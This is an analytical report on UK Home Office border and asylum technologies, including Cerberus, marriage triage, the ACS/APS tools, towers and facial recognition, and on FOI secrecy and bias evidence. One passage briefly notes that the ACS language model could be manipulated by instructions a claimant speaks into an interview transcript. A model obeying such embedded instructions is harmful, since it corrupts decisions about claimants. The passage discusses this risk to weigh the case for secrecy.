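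The Home Office has tried to fix its border data before. *The Legal Infrastructures of UK Border Control*, by the legal scholars Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, traces the history back to the Warnings Index, a watchlist from 1995 to which staff added names by hand. Semaphore, which began as a pilot in 2004, collected airlines' data and compared it with the watchlist. The Home Office abandoned a larger project, e-Borders, in 2010. That project failed partly because the contractor tried to make every airline send data in the same way. In 2015 it emerged that frontline officers had no access to Semaphore and were checking passports against copies of watchlists.

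A successor to e-Borders followed in 2014, and Cerberus came out of another programme that began in 2020. The name was in use by March 2021, when Rycroft and Smallwood put a senior official in charge of the project (*Cerberus Programme SRO Appointment Letter*, 2021).

### What the software does

The Home Office's *C22535* (2022), a notice to potential contractors, lists six functions for Cerberus: ingest, transform, enhance, match, assess risk and issue alerts. Suppose Marta books a last-minute flight from Lisbon to Manchester. Cerberus ingests her booking from the airline and transforms it into a common format, in which everything is a person, an object, a location or an event. Marta is a person, her phone number is an object and her home address is a location. Airlines can therefore keep their own formats, which avoids one of the problems that caused e-Borders to fail.

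The notice doesn't define "enhance" or "match". Enhancing presumably means adding other information, such as Marta's earlier trips, and matching means working out which records belong to the same person. A mistake in either step would affect every later step. If the software attached another Marta's smuggling conviction to her booking, her risk assessment would be wrong even if the assessment method were perfect.

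Cerberus then sorts travellers by risk into red, amber and green, its designers told Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche. Reds appear to pose a threat, greens are "really boring", and ambers have done something abnormal but not illegal. One designer wanted Cerberus to produce more ambers, since the reds should already be on a watchlist. Staff review the results and pass the promising ones to officers at the border. IBM had a £17 million contract for the platform that delivers these alerts and sends the outcomes back to Cerberus, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office partners with BAE Systems on border analytics*.

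### Cost and progress

BAE Systems, a British defence company, won a £38 million contract to develop Cerberus. The Home Office's *Cerberus Product Development and Associated Services* (2023) lists the contract's dates as 21 December 2022 to 20 August 2025. The department had planned an option to extend it by up to 12 months, so it would have ended by August 2026 even if extended.

Chiusi's complaint about dependence on foreign companies applies only partly to Cerberus. BAE is British, and the Home Office says it will own the intellectual property. But the software runs on Amazon's cloud, and Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche report that the Home Office cannot inspect the data centres.

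The Home Office has published two accounting officer assessments of Cerberus, in which a senior official confirms that the project is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. In 2022, Cerberus was already in use on some border movements. The Home Office put its whole-life cost at £198.2 million that year and expected the project to continue into 2024–25. By July 2024 the cost had risen to £241 million, according to the Home Office's *Accounting Officer Assessment*. Officials had also changed the period over which they counted costs, so the £43 million difference isn't necessarily an overrun.

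The planned end date has moved much further. In *Cerberus programme*, Romeo and Wood (2025) gave the project's closing date as 31 March 2030, appointed Kara Claxton to run it from November 2025, and confirmed approval for £34.89 million of spending.

The 2024 assessment puts future costs at £112 million and future benefits at £157 million, after discounting. Just over half of the benefits, £81.2 million, come from switching off older systems. Another £69.2 million comes from stopping more illicit goods and people, and without it the programme's costs would exceed its benefits. The case for Cerberus therefore depends on how well it finds threats. Officials forecast that it will help seize an extra 2.5 tonnes of class A drugs a year, up from 1.6 tonnes in the 2022 forecast. Neither assessment gives the share of alerts that turn out to be right.

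In 2022 the Home Office said Cerberus needed no new primary legislation, but two years later it was seeking legislation so that it could exchange data in bulk and use more of the tax authority's records. An internal review had found the programme "moderately compliant" on data governance, and the Home Office says it has since acted on its recommendations.

Major government projects also receive a red, amber or green rating for how likely they are to meet their objectives on time and within budget. A green rating would not show that Cerberus flags the right travellers. NISTA (2026), which oversees these projects, says the official in charge supplies the rating unless NISTA has reviewed or supported the project in the previous six months. Claxton could therefore be rating her own programme. NISTA cut its list from 189 projects to about 80 in April 2026, so Cerberus may no longer get a rating.

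### Watchlists, rules and trained models

A watchlist match is the simplest reason for an officer to stop Marta, but she can only match if an agency has already put her on the list. A separate system, Helios, now handles watchlists.

A rule about travel patterns could flag Marta even if no agency had heard of her. For example, it might pick out anyone who books less than a day before departure, uses a particular travel agent and goes home within 48 hours. A trained model could also flag her by combining many details of her journey into a score. She might score 0.83 without meeting any condition an official had written down.

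Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche's interviews partly answer Chiusi's complaint that the public cannot know whether Cerberus uses rules or machine learning. In 2022 and 2023 they spoke to six people from the Home Office and BAE, who insisted that Cerberus did "rules-based targeting" and did not yet use machine learning. Business analysts had asked border staff what risk looks like and turned the answers into rules. One designer admitted that describing the department as "AI powered" was "part of our sales pitch".

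So for those years, Chiusi's claim is slightly too strong. But the designers also planned to add machine learning. Software would first adjust each rule's weight and switch off rules that rarely found anything. Later, it would search the data for new patterns to propose to staff. Border officers were already labelling the results of their checks in a form that could train such models. The Home Office may have taken either step since 2023, and the public cannot tell which kind of software chooses travellers today.

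This matters for detecting racial profiling. An auditor could read written rules to find any that name a country or rely on something closely connected with ethnicity. With a trained model, the auditor would have to compare how often it flags different groups and how often officers then find something. That comparison would be worth making for rules too, because a rule that looks neutral can still mostly affect one group.

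Written rules can also contain the prejudices of the people who suggested them. The designers knew that an officer's instinct, or "copper's nose", could amount to distrust of people from a certain country who look a certain way. They said the Home Office deletes sensitive details from booking records, such as a request for a halal meal, but someone's route and travel history can still reveal a lot about their background. In 2023, checking the data for bias was "a longer-term thing".

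The researchers asked about a traveller who makes a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. One interviewee replied that pilgrimages are very normal and common in the data, so Cerberus would search for something stranger. Another said he would look for a flight that didn't fit, such as a trip to Saudi Arabia by someone who nearly always flies to Majorca. But many Muslims make the pilgrimage to Mecca only once, so a rule about unusual journeys could flag them without mentioning religion.

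### The base-rate problem

Any system that looks for rare threats among huge numbers of travellers will produce mostly false alerts unless it is extraordinarily accurate. BAE Systems (2023) reports 300 million passenger journeys a year. Undated Home Office slides give just over 140 million arrivals, so BAE's figure probably includes departures. The percentages below would be the same with either number.

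If 3,000 of the 300 million journeys involved a real threat, a system that caught 90% of them would produce 2,700 true alerts. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other journeys, it would produce about 300,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. Officers would get about 830 alerts a day, of which seven or eight would be right.

The table varies these invented numbers. In every row, the system catches 90% of the threats.

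| Journeys with a real threat | Other journeys wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,700 | 300,000 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% | 2,700 | 30,000 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.001% | 2,700 | 3,000 | 47% |
| 300,000 | 0.1% | 270,000 | 300,000 | 47% |

With only 3,000 threats, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent journey in 100,000 if about half of its alerts were to be right. If threats were 100 times as common, as in the last row, it could wrongly flag one in 1,000 and get the same result. Whether Cerberus can predict threats therefore depends on what the Home Office counts as one. Romeo and Wood describe a system for every kind of threat, and while terrorists are extremely rare among travellers, people carrying undeclared cigarettes are more common.

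Cerberus may flag more people than the imaginary system. One interviewee said its whole point was to whittle the data down to "the one per cent that's actually interesting". If that meant 1% of passenger journeys, Cerberus would flag three million a year. Even if those included all 3,000 threats, only one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

### What a false alert costs

A low success rate is not enough reason to reject Cerberus. Border Force can't check everyone, and in the first row of the table, only one in 100,000 travellers picked at random would be a threat. The imaginary system does almost 900 times better. The Home Office could also reasonably argue that Cerberus should reduce pointless checks if it is more accurate than the officers' guesswork it replaces.

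What officers do after an alert also matters. One of the designers described a traveller whose own data looked harmless but who fitted the profile of a vulnerable person, and said that officers "might have a chat" with her. Asking 300,000 people an extra question or two is a minor imposition if it finds 2,700 serious threats, and some of the people questioned could be trafficking victims who need help, but detaining all 300,000 for hours would be indefensible.

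Combining data sources can remove many false alerts. Suppose the Home Office checks every alert in the first row against a second source, which confirms 90% of the real threats and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. That would leave 2,430 true alerts and about 3,000 false ones, so 45% would be right, but the system would miss 570 threats instead of 300. The calculation assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated. If both flag Marta because she booked late, the second adds very little.

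Human review could also help, but Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche were told that officers have ten to fifteen seconds to accept or reject a result. At 15 seconds each, one person could review all the alerts in the first row in about 1,260 hours, less than a year's full-time work, but 15 seconds isn't long enough to investigate an alert. The screen also doesn't show how Cerberus reached its result, so an officer has little basis for disagreeing with it.

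Even a light check becomes a burden if the same people face it every time they travel. A random system would spread its 300,000 false alerts across many travellers, but a rule about a route or a travel agent will keep flagging the people who use that route or agent.

Some travellers could end up on a watchlist because of a past booking. An official gave the researchers the example of a sniffer dog that found a passenger carrying a lot of cash. Analysts would study the passenger's booking, write a rule to flag similar ones, and apply it to old records. They would put the people they found on a watchlist. The official was pleased with the method because it led to "lots more cash". But an innocent traveller who had once made a similar booking would be on a list meant for known threats, and an officer who saw the match might not know that the booking was the only reason for it.

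## What remains undisclosed, and how is it withheld?

The Home Office has published what Cerberus costs but not how often its alerts are right. If Marta, the traveller from Lisbon, requested that figure under the Freedom of Information Act, the Home Office would have to release it if it already held it, unless one of the Act's grounds for refusal applied. It wouldn't have to collect data it had never recorded.

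### The grounds for refusal

Four grounds matter most for the systems in Chiusi's report.

| Ground | What the Home Office has to show | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| National security (section 24) | Secrecy is required to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Law enforcement (section 31) | Release would harm, or would be likely to harm, work such as preventing crime or running immigration controls | Yes |
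| Commercial interests (section 43) | Release would harm, or would be likely to harm, the business interests of a supplier or of the department itself | Yes |
| Cost (section 12) | Finding the information would take more than 24 hours of work, which the rules price at £600 | No |

"Likely" here requires only a real and significant risk of harm, even if the harm probably won't happen. But under the public interest test, the Home Office must release the information unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for openness, so if the two are equally strong, Marta should get it.

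The cost limit applies no matter how important the information is. Officials count the time needed to find and extract it, and they may add together similar requests that one person or group sends within 60 working days. They must also give reasonable advice on how to narrow a request that is too broad.

Exemptions apply to specific information, not whole documents, so officials are supposed to redact the exempt passages and release the rest. For example, the Home Office responded to a request about aerial surveillance of migrants by releasing a redacted contract, and the ICO (2022) ruled that it could withhold the redacted parts. The ICO's full notice records that the department first relied on the exemptions for personal and commercial information and added the one for law enforcement only "at a late stage". A requester can therefore spend months contesting one exemption and then face another.

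### The routes of appeal

If the Home Office refused Marta's request, she would first ask it for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a separate watchdog, explained this route in 2025 to someone asking about the sentry towers on the Channel coast. Marta could then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can look at the facts afresh. After that, she could appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but only on points of law.

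Marta has to argue about a document she has never seen, though the Commissioner and the tribunal can read it. Officials are often the only witnesses who know what is in it. In an appeal decision about Border Force information, published by the National Archives, the tribunal took most of its factual background from a statement by the head of Border Force's maritime command. The statement may well have been accurate, but the appellant would have struggled to show any errors in it. The Commissioner had already found that the Home Office sent its refusal after the 20-day deadline, but had not ordered it to take any action.

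A requester can also win a ruling and still not get the information. Two ICO rulings concerned the systems in which the Home Office stored information about a drone incident at Gatwick Airport. In August 2025, the ICO ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the department could not refuse to confirm or deny whether it held the information sought in the first part of a request. In February 2026, an ICO decision with the same title allowed the department to withhold the first part of what appears to be the same request, on national security grounds.

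The tribunal can be an equally slow way to obtain very little. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a 2026 judgment, the Commissioner conceded that the names of 26 Home Office reports were not exempt, because the department had already given them to Williams in 2019. The Commissioner still defended withholding the other titles and the contents of every report. According to the copy of the judgment on Open Court Data, Williams had complained that nobody explained why each piece of information had to stay secret or considered how old it was. Neither his case nor the Gatwick one concerned AI, but a request about Cerberus would go through the same process.

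### Is national security the usual reason?

Chiusi writes that officials "routinely invoke 'national security'" to block requests, and the Electronic Immigration Network reports that this exemption has often limited the Home Office's replies. Chiusi may have letters that support his claim, but several of the Commissioner's published rulings on border technology were decided on law enforcement grounds instead.

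In one case, the ICO (2026) decided on 23 March that the Home Office could refuse most of a request about how the national border operates, because the answers could harm crime prevention and immigration controls. The department had already said whether it uses a single national IT platform.

Eight days later, the Home Office did worse in a case about a surveillance tower. The department had cited law enforcement and commercial interests, but the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the law enforcement exemption covered only some of the information. The ICO ordered the department to release three parts of what the requester wanted, and to reply again on four others because it had left unclear what it held. In July 2026, after the department had provided some information in response to another tower request, the ICO let it withhold the rest on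 law enforcement grounds.

These rulings are a small sample, and they cover only refusals that someone took to the Commissioner. Storey, who investigated Anduril's towers, told shado mag's *The dark data supply chain* that public bodies consistently cited the national interest, "specifically from a security perspective", which could describe either exemption. The difference still matters, because the narrower definition of national security that Chiusi recommends would not have led to the release of the information in these three cases. The Home Office didn't rely on national security to withhold it.

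### IPIC and the marriage criteria

Privacy International requested information about IPIC for a year and received only some training materials, and only after a complaint to the Commissioner. It filled gaps with documents from Public Law Project and the solicitors' firms Duncan Lewis and Wilson. The Home Office still refused to give specific information about how the tool works, arguing that migrants would use that information to "game" the system.

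That argument is reasonable for some rules. If people knew that IPIC flagged anyone who had missed two reporting appointments, they could miss one and attend the next. It is weaker for characteristics that nobody can change. IPIC can filter cases by nationality, and knowing that wouldn't help a man from Ghana avoid the filter.

In other cases, a person would "game" a rule by obeying it. Privacy International also found an unpublished policy on GPS ankle tags that seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. The Home Office's tag review tool then counts the breach against the wearer. A wearer who knew this would charge the battery more carefully, and the Home Office presumably wants wearers to do that.

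The same problem arises with the marriage triage tool's eight criteria, which the Home Office refused to release. A couple can't change their ages, but a fixer who arranges sham marriages could pair people of similar ages if he knew that an age gap counted against them. The Home Office therefore has some reason to keep the exact criteria and weights secret. It has much less reason to withhold the share of red-rated couples who turned out to be genuine, since that number wouldn't help a fixer.

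### The requests about ACS and APS

More is publicly known about the two asylum tools because campaigners and MPs worked together. Ribeiro-Addy and Denyer tabled eleven written questions between March and August 2026, and ORG made FOI requests. Ministers can decline to answer a parliamentary question, but their answers go on the public record.

Open Rights Group (ORG) lists six FOI responses among its sources, while Illingworth counts ten requests, of which the Home Office refused five on cost, leaving five answers. ORG and Illingworth are probably counting different things, since a refusal letter is also a response and may contain something useful. Neither explains the difference, but on either count roughly half of the requests produced an answer that ORG could use.

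A refusal on cost is not good evidence of a cover-up, because ORG may have asked for too much at once, or the Home Office may have combined several requests about the same two tools. But it can still be informative. If officials would need more than 24 hours to find out how often caseworkers report errors in APS, for instance, probably nobody checks that number regularly.

The Home Office refused to disclose the prompts or details of staff training and how it tests the tools. In June, Open Rights Group complained that the department had published no data protection assessment, equality assessment or operating procedure for either tool. By October, the department had disclosed data protection assessments with passages blacked out. The minister referred to a general training package called "AI for all" but did not describe its content or length.

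Some of what the department did disclose is hard to rely on. ORG says the ministers' letters and the FOI responses conflict on what training caseworkers receive, how mature the tools are and what testing the tools have had. This is believable, because Norris had given MPs incompatible answers about whether ACS was live. Different teams often draft the replies, so the conflict could come from carelessness rather than concealment, but an outsider can't tell which version is true.

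Security is a plausible reason for keeping the ACS prompt secret, because people can sometimes manipulate a language model by slipping instructions into the text it reads, and knowing the prompt makes this easier. But a claimant would have to speak the instruction aloud in the interview, and the caseworker would have to type it into the transcript. Manipulation is also more dangerous where nobody reads the original text, and the Home Office insists that caseworkers do.

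The Home Office told WIRED that it had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations" of its asylum tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The statement gives no publication date.

### The towers and the missing impact assessment

By April 2025, Storey had made 17 FOI requests for his research on the towers. He wrote to the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the coastguard agency, the courts service and the Crown Prosecution Service. He has also made nine complaints to the Commissioner about delays and inadequate replies.

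He eventually received a partial answer about what happens to the data. According to shado mag, the Home Office told him that it does not collect the data for asylum cases and that "it is difficult to see how" anyone could use the data in such cases. The department confirmed that information from its surveillance systems had featured in criminal trials, but would "neither confirm nor deny" which systems had supplied it.

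The Home Office also told Storey that Anduril's towers do not "collect, store or process any personal data", so it did not need to assess their effects on privacy. This could be true if the cameras show only boats and blurred figures, but not if a court has used tower footage to identify the person steering, because an image of an identifiable person is personal data. The trial evidence may have come from drones or aircraft instead, but the refusal to name the systems prevents anyone from checking.

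Data protection law also lets anyone ask an organisation for the information it holds about them, and Storey hopes that some of the people filmed crossing the Channel will do so. He worries that the Home Office will reply that the towers hold no personal data.

### The claim about a researcher

Chiusi's most serious charge about secrecy is that the authorities have, at least once, put pressure on a researcher to retract work that was already public. He makes the charge in one sentence of his summary, and Open Rights Group repeats it in its press release. Neither text names the researcher or the authority, describes the findings or gives a date.

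Storey published tower locations that the Home Office wanted to keep secret, but that does not establish that he is the researcher. His article and his interview with shado mag describe refusals and delays, and neither mentions pressure to withdraw anything.

Chiusi's sentence could describe an official who politely asked for one location to be taken off a map, or one who threatened to prosecute someone over an accuracy study they had written. The second would be far worse than refusing an FOI request, because it would suppress something the public already had. Without the details, the claim is an allegation about one unidentified case and is little evidence of how officials usually behave.

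### What is known about each system

The middle column of the table covers what came out through FOI requests, leaks, campaigners' documents and researchers' interviews. The Home Office has refused to release some of the items in the last column and simply hasn't published others.

| System | What the Home Office or government published | What others had to obtain | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
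| ACS | Pilot evaluation, including the 9% of summaries withdrawn; ministers' answers | Results of the 203 checks after rollout; how a summary fails; redacted data protection assessment | Prompt; full assessments; number of summaries produced |
| APS | Pilot evaluation; ministers' answers | Redacted data protection assessment | Error rate in daily use; full assessments |
| IPIC | Very little | Training materials; types of data; the ten filters | Rules; how often officials accept a recommendation |
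| Marriage triage tool | Legal basis of the referral scheme | Red and green ratings; use of machine learning; warning about age discrimination | The eight criteria; what counted as a sham in the training data; accuracy |
| Facial age estimation | Guide to the plans; supplier and contract value | Internal report on tests of seven algorithms | Impact assessments; cut-off age |
| Phone searches | The power to take phones | Number of extractions in 2020 | Name and purpose of any AI software; number of phones it has analysed |
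| Live facial recognition | Policy; procedures; data protection assessment; threshold and results for November 2025 | Little of importance | Share of watchlisted people the cameras miss; explanation of the February 2026 arrests |
| Surveillance towers | Contract and tender notices | Use of surveillance data in trials; reason for having no data protection assessment | Official locations; detection and error rates; effect on rescues |
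| Drones and satellites | Very little | Redacted contract for aerial surveillance | Satellite operator; what the AI does; results |
| Cerberus | Two accounting officer assessments; contract notices; appointment letters | Designers' descriptions of its rules in 2022 and 2023 | Whether it now uses machine learning; its rules; share of alerts that are right |

The Home Office has disclosed more about facial recognition than about any other technology on the list, although it is one of the most controversial. It released the policy, procedures and privacy assessment for facial recognition without campaigners having to obtain each document separately. It has volunteered almost nothing about the marriage tool, which has been running since 2019.

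### The algorithm register

On the standard form for the government's algorithm register, departments are asked to describe a tool's purpose, the data it uses, people's role in the decision and the main risks. The register covers algorithmic tools in general, so the Home Office's insistence that IPIC is a set of rules would not by itself exclude the tool.

According to Illingworth, the Home Office had a single entry on the register in October 2026, on visitor visas, so none of the systems in the table was listed. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had registered tools that summarise text. Their entries make it hard to argue that such software is too sensitive or too minor to list.

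The Home Office says that work on its asylum tools began before the register became mandatory, and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". That might excuse a missing entry during the 2024 pilot, but it is a poor excuse in October 2026, when asylum decision-makers everywhere had been using APS for 15 months. The department could have made registration a condition of each rollout.

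Ministers also turned down an independent audit, saying the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". Every asylum caseworker already has the tools, though the tools may well still be changing. A register entry can be updated as a tool changes, and an early audit would be more useful than one done after thousands of decisions.

An entry would give a solicitor the basic facts without a six-month investigation. It would also commit the Home Office to one description of each tool, which would help address the conflicting answers ORG received. It would not settle the main arguments about accuracy, and it need not include the prompt.

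### What asylum claimants are told

Anna Turley, the asylum minister, acknowledged in an August 2026 letter quoted by Illingworth that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their case. An FOI response he also quotes confirms that the department did not tell interviewees about ACS during the pilot either.

Claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary made from it. If a woman's summary leaves out her second arrest and the caseworker refuses her claim, her solicitor will look for the mistake in the documents they have, where the arrest appears as she described it. Unless the solicitor knows that ACS exists, they have no reason to suspect that the caseworker relied on a different account.

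The Home Office is more open with some other groups. At Holyhead, its procedures require signs that warn ferry passengers about the cameras. Privacy International found that people with GPS tags received inconsistent and incomplete information about the tool that reviews their tagging, while people whose cases IPIC picks out received none.

There is no obvious security reason for not telling asylum claimants that software will summarise their interviews. A claimant who knew this might state the important facts more clearly or repeat them at the end, which would help the caseworker. Telling everyone would take one sentence in the interview invitation. Showing claimants the summary would take more work, since some would need an interpreter and some would dispute it, but it would let them point out omissions.

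### How accurate is "near-total secrecy"?

The phrase is too strong as a description of everything in the report. The Home Office published the evaluation that gave ACS's critics their 9% figure. It has also published two assessments of Cerberus with costs and expected benefits, and Open Rights Group calls the project "obscure" in a press release that links to one of them. The Home Office publishes tenders too, and shado mag reports one from June 2026 for further maritime surveillance, worth nearly £120 million, about ten times the value in the July 2025 notice.

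However, most of these documents were written for people who approve spending or bid for contracts. They show how many tonnes of drugs officials expect Cerberus to help seize, but not whether it flags Muslims more often than other travellers. Contract notices can also come too late to influence anything. Anduril's appeared almost three years after the work began.

The phrase is nearly right for a few systems. The public does not know which AI software, if any, searches migrants' phones, or what AI does with satellite images of the Channel. The phrase is also nearly right for the marriage tool. A couple can learn that the tool exists and rates them red or green, but not why it rated them red or how often it is wrong.

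The Home Office most consistently fails to publish evidence of how well its systems work once officials are using them. The ACS pilot has a public evaluation, but the rollout doesn't. Even the facial recognition results omit the share of wanted people the cameras miss. It would be more accurate for ORG to say that the Home Office is fairly open about what it buys but secretive about whether it works. That charge is less dramatic than ORG's but still serious, because officials are asking the public to trust tools whose record the public can't examine.

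### The case for some secrecy

The Home Office does have adversaries who would use what it published. When it refused to give Storey the tower locations and contract details in March 2024, it argued that smuggling gangs could develop "countervailing activity" and plan new routes. These gangs can organise 41,000 crossings a year, so they can certainly read what the government publishes online. Announcing the February exercise at Holyhead may also have led people on the watchlist to stay away.

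The argument for withholding the tower locations is weaker than it looks, because the towers stand near coastal paths and a gang with a car could find them in a weekend, much as Storey did. The Home Office has a strong case for withholding when a radar is out of service and which stretch of water it covers badly, since nobody can see these things from a footpath.

Officials can also argue that harmless facts add up to a harmful picture. In the Williams case, the Commissioner could "clearly see the risk to national security" because disclosure would reveal the full extent of what the Home Office unit behind the reports was doing. This argument is sometimes correct, but officials could make it about any fact, so Williams was right to ask for a reason specific to each piece of information.

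A useful test of whether disclosing a document would do harm is what a smuggler or a sham-marriage fixer would do differently after reading it. Some people could use IPIC's exact rules to avoid attention. An equality assessment would help them very little, and the Home Office could redact any sentence that revealed a rule. Knowing whether Cerberus uses written rules or machine learning would not help anyone smuggle drugs.

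The share of alerts that were correct, which Marta wanted, would pass this test if the Home Office published one overall figure a year, because a smuggler couldn't use it to choose a flight. A smuggler might be able to use a breakdown by airport and route, so the Home Office could fairly refuse to give Marta that.

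## Is there evidence that these systems discriminate?

Cerberus could have a good overall success rate even if most of its wrong alerts were about travellers from a few countries. Chiusi believes this kind of unfairness runs through the whole immigration system. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, he argues that deep learning algorithms, the type of machine learning behind most modern AI, find patterns in "datasets that contain hostile narratives about migration". Officials then act on the output, so the software influences enforcement as well as carrying it out. Their findings go into records that a later version of the software may learn from.

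The argument applies only to trained models, so it doesn't apply to IPIC if the Home Office describes it correctly. It also fits some trained models better than others. ACS's language model must have learned from plenty of hostile writing about migrants, and the marriage triage tool learned from past referrals. But facial recognition models learn from photographs, so if one is biased, the more likely cause is that the photographs include too few faces from some groups.

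Chiusi also argues that the systems encode discrimination because they rely on technologies "renowned for bias". That reputation is a good reason to test a product, but not a substitute for testing it, because products of the same type can differ enormously.

The charge of discrimination also combines three claims. The first is that the software makes more mistakes about some groups, which researchers can check by testing it on people whose age or identity they know. The second is that it flags some groups more often. The software's output will show whether it does, but not whether the flags are justified. The third is that the policy itself discriminates, in which case even perfectly accurate software would help carry it out.

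### Red lights by nationality

The best evidence of unequal flagging comes from the Home Office's own equality assessment of the marriage triage tool, which the Public Law Project obtained and which includes a graph of red lights by nationality. The highest rates, between 20% and 25%, were for Bulgarians, Greeks, Romanians and Albanians, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021). The Bureau gives that range only for these four nationalities, so the share of all couples who received a red light was probably lower, although one 2021 press report gave the same range for all couples.

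The nationalities registrars referred most often included Albanians, Indians, Pakistanis and Romanians. Indians and Pakistanis were not among those with the highest red-light rates, so the tool was not simply flagging the nationalities it assessed most.

Three of the four nationalities with the highest rates were from EU countries. At the time, registrars mainly referred couples in which at least one partner came from outside Europe's free movement area, so a Greek in these figures was probably marrying someone from outside it. The rate for Greeks may therefore reflect their partners as much as the Greeks themselves. Free movement gave some couples a real incentive to commit fraud, but officials knew this and may have referred these couples more readily whether or not their relationships were genuine.

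The equality assessment states that the tool uses nationality data but that nationality alone does not decide the result. It also confirms that the age difference between partners is one of the criteria. This criterion could indirectly affect nationalities unequally if couples from one country tended to have larger age gaps.

The Home Office told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the tool "is not indirectly biased", but in early 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", as Public Law Project reported. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage, and it can be lawful if there is a good enough justification. The tribunal ruled that the Home Office did not have to disclose the criteria, which was the issue before it, and left whether the tool was lawful to a possible judicial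 review.

The charity argues that the red-light rates are out of line with these nationalities' share of migration. This is the wrong comparison, because a country could send few migrants and still account for many sham marriages. The charity's better point is that nobody has published evidence, apart from the tool's own results, that these nationalities enter more sham marriages. The Home Office may have such evidence. Its equality assessment suggests that it reviewed the tool's effect on different nationalities separately, but the department has rejected FOI requests about that review.

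### Why a high flag rate is ambiguous

Suppose 1,000 couples from each of two countries, A and B, give notice of marriage. The tool gives a red light to 200 couples from A and 50 from B. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible explanations for the difference.

| | Sham marriages per 1,000 couples | Red lights | Sham marriages among the red lights | Red lights that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
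| Country B, in both explanations | 25 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Country A, if shams really are more common | 100 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Country A, if the criteria are biased | 25 | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The flag rates are 20% and 5% under either explanation, so the graph in the equality assessment can't be used to decide between them. The explanations differ in the last column, which shows how often red lights were right. If red lights were right much less often for couples from A than for couples from B, the tool would be flagging couples from A on weaker grounds.

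Even if the difference were real, the tool would put genuine couples from A at a disadvantage. It would give a red light to 120 of the 900 genuine couples from A (13%) but only 30 of the 975 from B (3%). A genuine couple from A would be over four times as likely to be investigated, because of what other couples from their country had done. Outcome data would show this disparity, but whether it is acceptable is a question of law and ethics.

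The outcomes also have to be reliable. If officials expect couples from A to be shams, they may treat a missing bank statement as proof, and the 10% in the last row could look like 40%. The Home Office could guard against this by investigating a random sample of couples from each country, whatever their rating, without telling the investigators what it was. With 200 couples from each country, it would expect to find about 20 shams from A and five from B if the difference were real, and about five from each if it were not.

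### The visa algorithm

The Home Office faced this problem before, with the visa-sorting tool it withdrew in August 2020. In their court challenge, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants argued that the tool's reliance on past visa data perpetuated discrimination against certain nationalities. ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* reports that the Home Office had declined to explain how the software worked. Foxglove's Martha Dark accused the department of hiding behind an immigration exemption in freedom of information law.

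Dark objected mainly to a feedback loop. She argued that past refusals kept a country on a list of undesirable nations, the tool then rated that country's citizens red, and officials refused them again.

This could happen even if the two countries' applicants were equally honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each country, and officials ought to refuse 100 from each. They examine the red-rated country's applications closely and catch 80 of the 100, but only glance at the other country's and catch 40. The refusal rates are 8% and 4%, so the red-rated country looks twice as risky in the records. A tool that relied on those records would keep rating its citizens red.

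No court ruled on whether the tool discriminated, but the episode shows that the Home Office was willing to sort people by nationality in a system it was using, and that it withdrew the tool only after a legal challenge. It does not show that Cerberus or the marriage tool has the same fault. But the marriage tool, which was also trained on past official decisions, had already been running for 16 months by then, and the Home Office kept using it.

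### Face recognition: one bad result and a better one

The largest measured gap between ethnic groups comes from a police system that is not used at ports. Officers across the UK use an algorithm from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested how often the algorithm returned a match for someone who was not in the database. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

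According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rates come from tests at a lower setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests says that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", and that a trained user and an investigating officer must check each possible match. A UK Parliament committee letter refers to allegations that police wrongly arrested men from minority ethnic groups after misidentifications, including one case after the laboratory's report. If the allegations are true, the human checks sometimes failed.

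Police had used facial recognition on the database since 2013, but the Home Office did not commission this test until winter 2023. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups.

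Cognitec also supplies the age estimation software that the Home Office plans to use in Dover. This is a different product from the one in the police tests, so the gap in those tests doesn't prove that the age estimation software is biased. But the gap is a good reason for the Home Office to publish the software's accuracy by ethnicity before anyone uses it on a child.

The cameras at Holyhead run a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police also use. According to the Home Office's *Equality Impact Assessment* for the trial, the National Physical Laboratory found that Black people set off more false alerts than Asian or white people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58. It found no statistically significant difference at 0.60 and 0.62, and no false alerts at 0.64, the setting used at Holyhead.

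The laboratory used 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and some police cadets. They walked in ordinary crowds past cameras at five police deployments in 2022, and the software compared them with a watchlist that included about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

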